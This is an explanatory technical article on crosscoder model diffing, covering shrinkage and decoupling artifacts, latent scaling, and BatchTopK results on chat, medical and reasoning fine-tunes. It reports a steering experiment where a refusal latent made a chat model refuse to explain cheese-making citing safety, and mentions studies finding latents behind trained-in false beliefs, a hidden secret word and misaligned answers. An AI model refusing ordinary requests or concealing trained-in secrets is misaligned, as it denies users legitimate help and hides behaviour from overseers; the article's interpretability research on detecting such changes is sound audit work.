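This is the same shrinkage that affects ordinary sparse autoencoders, but here it acts on each model separately because the penalty adds the two lengths. If the penalty were instead $0.4\sqrt{A^2 + B^2}$, which uses the length of both directions joined into one vector, the best values would be 0.31 and 0.13, which keep the 40% ratio. Lindsey and colleagues chose the sum because they wanted the crosscoder to bring out latents specific to one model.

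### Latent decoupling

A crosscoder can also divide one shared concept between two latents. Suppose that a concept has the same direction and a strength of 1 in both models, but the models use it on slightly different inputs. Out of ten inputs, six activate it in both models, two only in the chat model and two only in the base model. Ignoring shrinkage, two dictionaries rebuild these activations equally well:

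| Dictionary | Latents | Total penalty | Total activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared, chat-only and base-only | 3 | $6 \times 2\lambda + 2\lambda + 2\lambda = 16\lambda$ | 10 |
| Chat-only and base-only | 2 | $8\lambda + 8\lambda = 16\lambda$ | 16 |

Both dictionaries have the same loss, and the one with two latents leaves a latent free to represent something else. But its chat-only latent is misleading, because the base model also has the concept on six of the eight inputs where that latent fires.

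Decoupling produces model-specific latents in pairs. This may explain why an earlier paper, *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* by Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, found nearly equal numbers of latents exclusive to each of the two models it compared. The interpretable latents in the two groups also fired in similar contexts. The paper reproduced this symmetry in synthetic data when both models had the same concepts but did not always activate them together.

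### Checking a latent against the base model

To detect both artifacts, Minder and colleagues developed latent scaling. They take a latent's values and its chat direction, and find the multiplier that best fits the base model's activations:

$$\beta_j^{\text{base}} = \arg\min_\beta \sum_i \lVert \beta f_j(x_i)\, d_j^{\text{chat}} - h^{\text{base}}(x_i)\rVert^2 = \frac{\sum_i f_j(x_i)\; d_j^{\text{chat}}\cdot h^{\text{base}}(x_i)}{\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert^2 \sum_i f_j(x_i)^2}.$$

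They do the same for the chat model and divide the first multiplier by the second. A ratio near 0 means the latent is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means both models have the concept equally. The ratio is 0.4 in the shrinkage example and 0.75 (6/8) in the decoupling example.

Repeating the calculation on parts of the activations shows which artifact is responsible. A decoupled concept appears in the crosscoder's reconstruction of the base model, because another latent supplies it there. A shrunken concept appears in the reconstruction error, because no latent supplies it. The decoupling example has a reconstruction ratio of 0.75 and an error ratio of 0, while the shrinkage example has a reconstruction ratio of 0 and an error ratio of 0.4. (The error calculation leaves out the latent under test, so that its own contribution counts as unexplained in both models.)

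Minder and colleagues applied the check to a crosscoder with 73,728 latents, trained on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. Of the 3,176 latents that appeared to be chat-only ($\Delta$ of at least 0.9), 2,132 (67%) failed the check because their ratio was above 0.6. They describe this as a high reconstruction ratio, so the count mainly reflects decoupling and would miss the shrinkage example. Error ratios of up to about 0.5 show that shrinkage also occurred, so the share of misleading latents is probably higher than 67%.

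They also found 109 pairs of a chat-only and a base-only latent whose directions were almost the same (cosine similarity above 0.9). In about 60% of these pairs, the two latents fired mainly in different contexts. In such cases, both models have the concept but differ in when they use it.

### Replacing the penalty with BatchTopK

A BatchTopK crosscoder limits the number of active latents but does not penalise the lengths of their directions. An active latent can therefore add to the base reconstruction without any extra penalty, so nothing pushes it towards complete shrinkage. The limit also discourages decoupling, because the two-latent dictionary in the example needs 16 activations instead of 10.

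Minder and colleagues trained both kinds of crosscoder on five pairs of models, with similar sparsity within each pair. The table shows how many latents appeared to be specific to the fine-tuned model and what share of them failed the check:

| Fine-tuned model | L1: apparent | L1: failed | BatchTopK: apparent | BatchTopK: failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, chat | 3,176 | 67.1% | 134 | 0.7% |
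| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 2,442 | 49.5% | 97 | 13.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, chat | 1,844 | 58.1% | 17 | 11.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B, medical | 246 | 95.5% | 0 | – |
| Qwen 1.5B, reasoning | 59 | 98.3% | 0 | – |

These errors can mislead people about what fine-tuning changed. For the reasoning model, someone using the L1 crosscoder could report that fine-tuning added 59 concepts, even though 58 of them failed the check. A developer who found an apparently new latent for flattery might blame the fine-tuning data and replace that data, even though the model learned the concept in its original training.

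BatchTopK also found more latents that were truly specific to the chat model. On Gemma 2 2B, the BatchTopK crosscoder had 979 latents with both ratios below 0.4, compared with 201 for the L1 crosscoder. Most of the 979 had a $\Delta$ below 0.9, so the usual cutoff misses them.

The 134 chat-only latents that BatchTopK found for Gemma are easy to interpret. Several respond to different reasons for refusing a request, such as harmful instructions or stereotypes. One fires when a user states something false, for example that the Eiffel Tower is in Texas. Another responds much more strongly to "When were you scared?" than to "When are people scared?" About 40% of the 134 fire mostly on the special markers that separate the user's turns from the model's.

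When Minder and colleagues added the direction of the harmful-instructions latent to the chat model's activations, the model at first refused to explain how to make cheese, citing safety. When they added the direction of the stereotypes latent, it objected to stereotypes instead. Both answers still gave some information about cheese later on, so the latents affected the start of the answer more than the rest.

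### Causal tests on the chat model's predictions

Minder and colleagues tested more systematically how much of the difference in behaviour a set of latents accounts for. They added the latents' chat directions to the base model's activations and passed the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. They then measured the KL divergence between the predictions of this hybrid and those of the real chat model. The divergence is zero when the two sets of predictions are identical.

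They ranked 3,176 latents from each crosscoder by $\Delta$ and compared the top half with the bottom half. Near the start of a reply, the top half of the BatchTopK latents reduced the divergence by 50% and the bottom half by only 6%. The top half of the L1 latents did about as well as the bottom half or worse. Decoupling may explain this, because adding a concept that the base model already has makes that concept too strong. Ranking the L1 latents by latent scaling instead picked out a half that worked nearly as well as the best BatchTopK half.

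When all the latents were used, both crosscoders reduced the divergence by about 78% near the start of a reply and 59% over whole replies. The L1 crosscoder therefore captured as much of the difference in behaviour as the BatchTopK crosscoder, but the direction lengths did not show which latents were responsible.

Over whole replies, adding the crosscoder's reconstruction error, the part of the chat model's activations it failed to rebuild, worked slightly better than adding the part it did rebuild. A much simpler change, which used the chat model's real activations only at the turn markers, worked as well as the best half of the latents or slightly better. The latents therefore have real effects, but they leave much of what chat training changed unexplained.

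### Small changes that BatchTopK misses

BatchTopK introduces a different bias, towards latents shared by both models. It selects a latent that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model, or 1.2 in total, over one that reduces it by 1.0 in the chat model alone. Minder and colleagues tried setting a separate limit on active latents for each model. This produced more chat-only latents but also more decoupling, and it did not increase the number of latents that passed the check.

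Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, found a similar trade-off when they reserved part of the dictionary for each model. On synthetic data, their crosscoder recovered more of the concepts exclusive to one model, but it usually mislabelled more latents as exclusive. They accept this for safety audits, where missing a dangerous change is worse than investigating a false alarm.

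The bias matters most when fine-tuning changes very little. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models trained for narrow behaviours, such as believing a false fact about baking or hiding a secret word. BatchTopK crosscoders found a latent that controlled the behaviour in at most five of them. The paper's method, which also trains some latents to predict the difference between the two models' activations, found such a latent in all ten. The table's zeros for the medical and reasoning models are therefore weak evidence that fine-tuning added nothing.

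As a control, Kassem and colleagues compared two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B and found no latents specific to either. This test is easy because the difference their method learns to predict is always zero. Using a copy fine-tuned on ordinary text would be a harder test, because its activations would change without any new behaviour to find.

A simpler alternative is to train an ordinary sparse autoencoder on the chat activations minus the base activations. *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* (Dumas, Minder and Nanda, 2025) reports that this closed 88% of the gap in predictions between the models, compared with about 60% for the crosscoder. But subtraction removes information about which concepts the base model already had. A concept whose strength grows from 0.2 to 0.5 leaves the same difference as a new concept with strength 0.3, so researchers still need latent scaling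 to tell them apart.

### Shared latents with different directions

Comparing lengths can also hide a difference between models. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati, 2026) compares two small models with different architectures. The standard crosscoder classed many latents as shared because their directions in the two models had similar lengths, even though the cosine similarity between those directions was near zero. The paper concludes that the crosscoder overestimated how much the models share.

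The evidence for this is weak, because the models were trained separately from scratch. Such models can represent the same concept in unrelated directions, so we should expect a cosine similarity near zero even for a concept they share. Cosine similarity is more informative for a base model and its fine-tuned version, because the fine-tuned version starts from the base model's weights. For Gemma 2 2B, 90% of the shared latents in the L1 crosscoder had a similarity above 0.9, compared with 61% in the BatchTopK crosscoder. Some of the changes that the BatchTopK crosscoder finds may therefore be among its shared latents, where a search for chat-only latents would miss them.

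### New concepts and new uses of old ones

Even a latent that passes the check may not represent a new concept. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that a crosscoder cannot distinguish a concept learned in fine-tuning from an old one that the chat model uses in new situations. Kassem and colleagues found evidence of such reuse. The original model also gave misaligned answers when they added the direction of a misalignment latent to it, so its later layers could already respond to that direction.

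Yu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding On-Policy Distillation*, designed a way to measure changes in latent use in a small model, the student, that learns from a larger or better-trained teacher's scoring of its answers. Their BatchTopK crosscoder reads the student before training, the student after training and the teacher together, so a latent's value does not show which model made it fire. They therefore filled both student positions with activations from one version of the student, then from the other, while keeping the teacher's activations fixed. Comparing the two results shows which latents start or stop firing because of training.

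No latent belonged mainly to the trained student, and over 98% of the frequently used latents changed their firing rate by less than 20%. With one teacher, a latent for the word "Wait" fired 35% less often after training, close to the teacher's rate. Yu and colleagues conclude that this training changes how the student uses existing concepts and does not add new ones.

The lack of new latents only weakly supports that conclusion, because BatchTopK crosscoders are biased towards shared latents and miss small changes. An intervention gives better evidence that changes in latent use matter. Some students were first trained on the teacher's written answers, which made the later training more effective. When Yu and colleagues imposed the resulting changes in latent use on a student that had skipped this step, its accuracy rose close to that of the students that had completed it. Applying the same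 changes to shuffled latents had no such effect.
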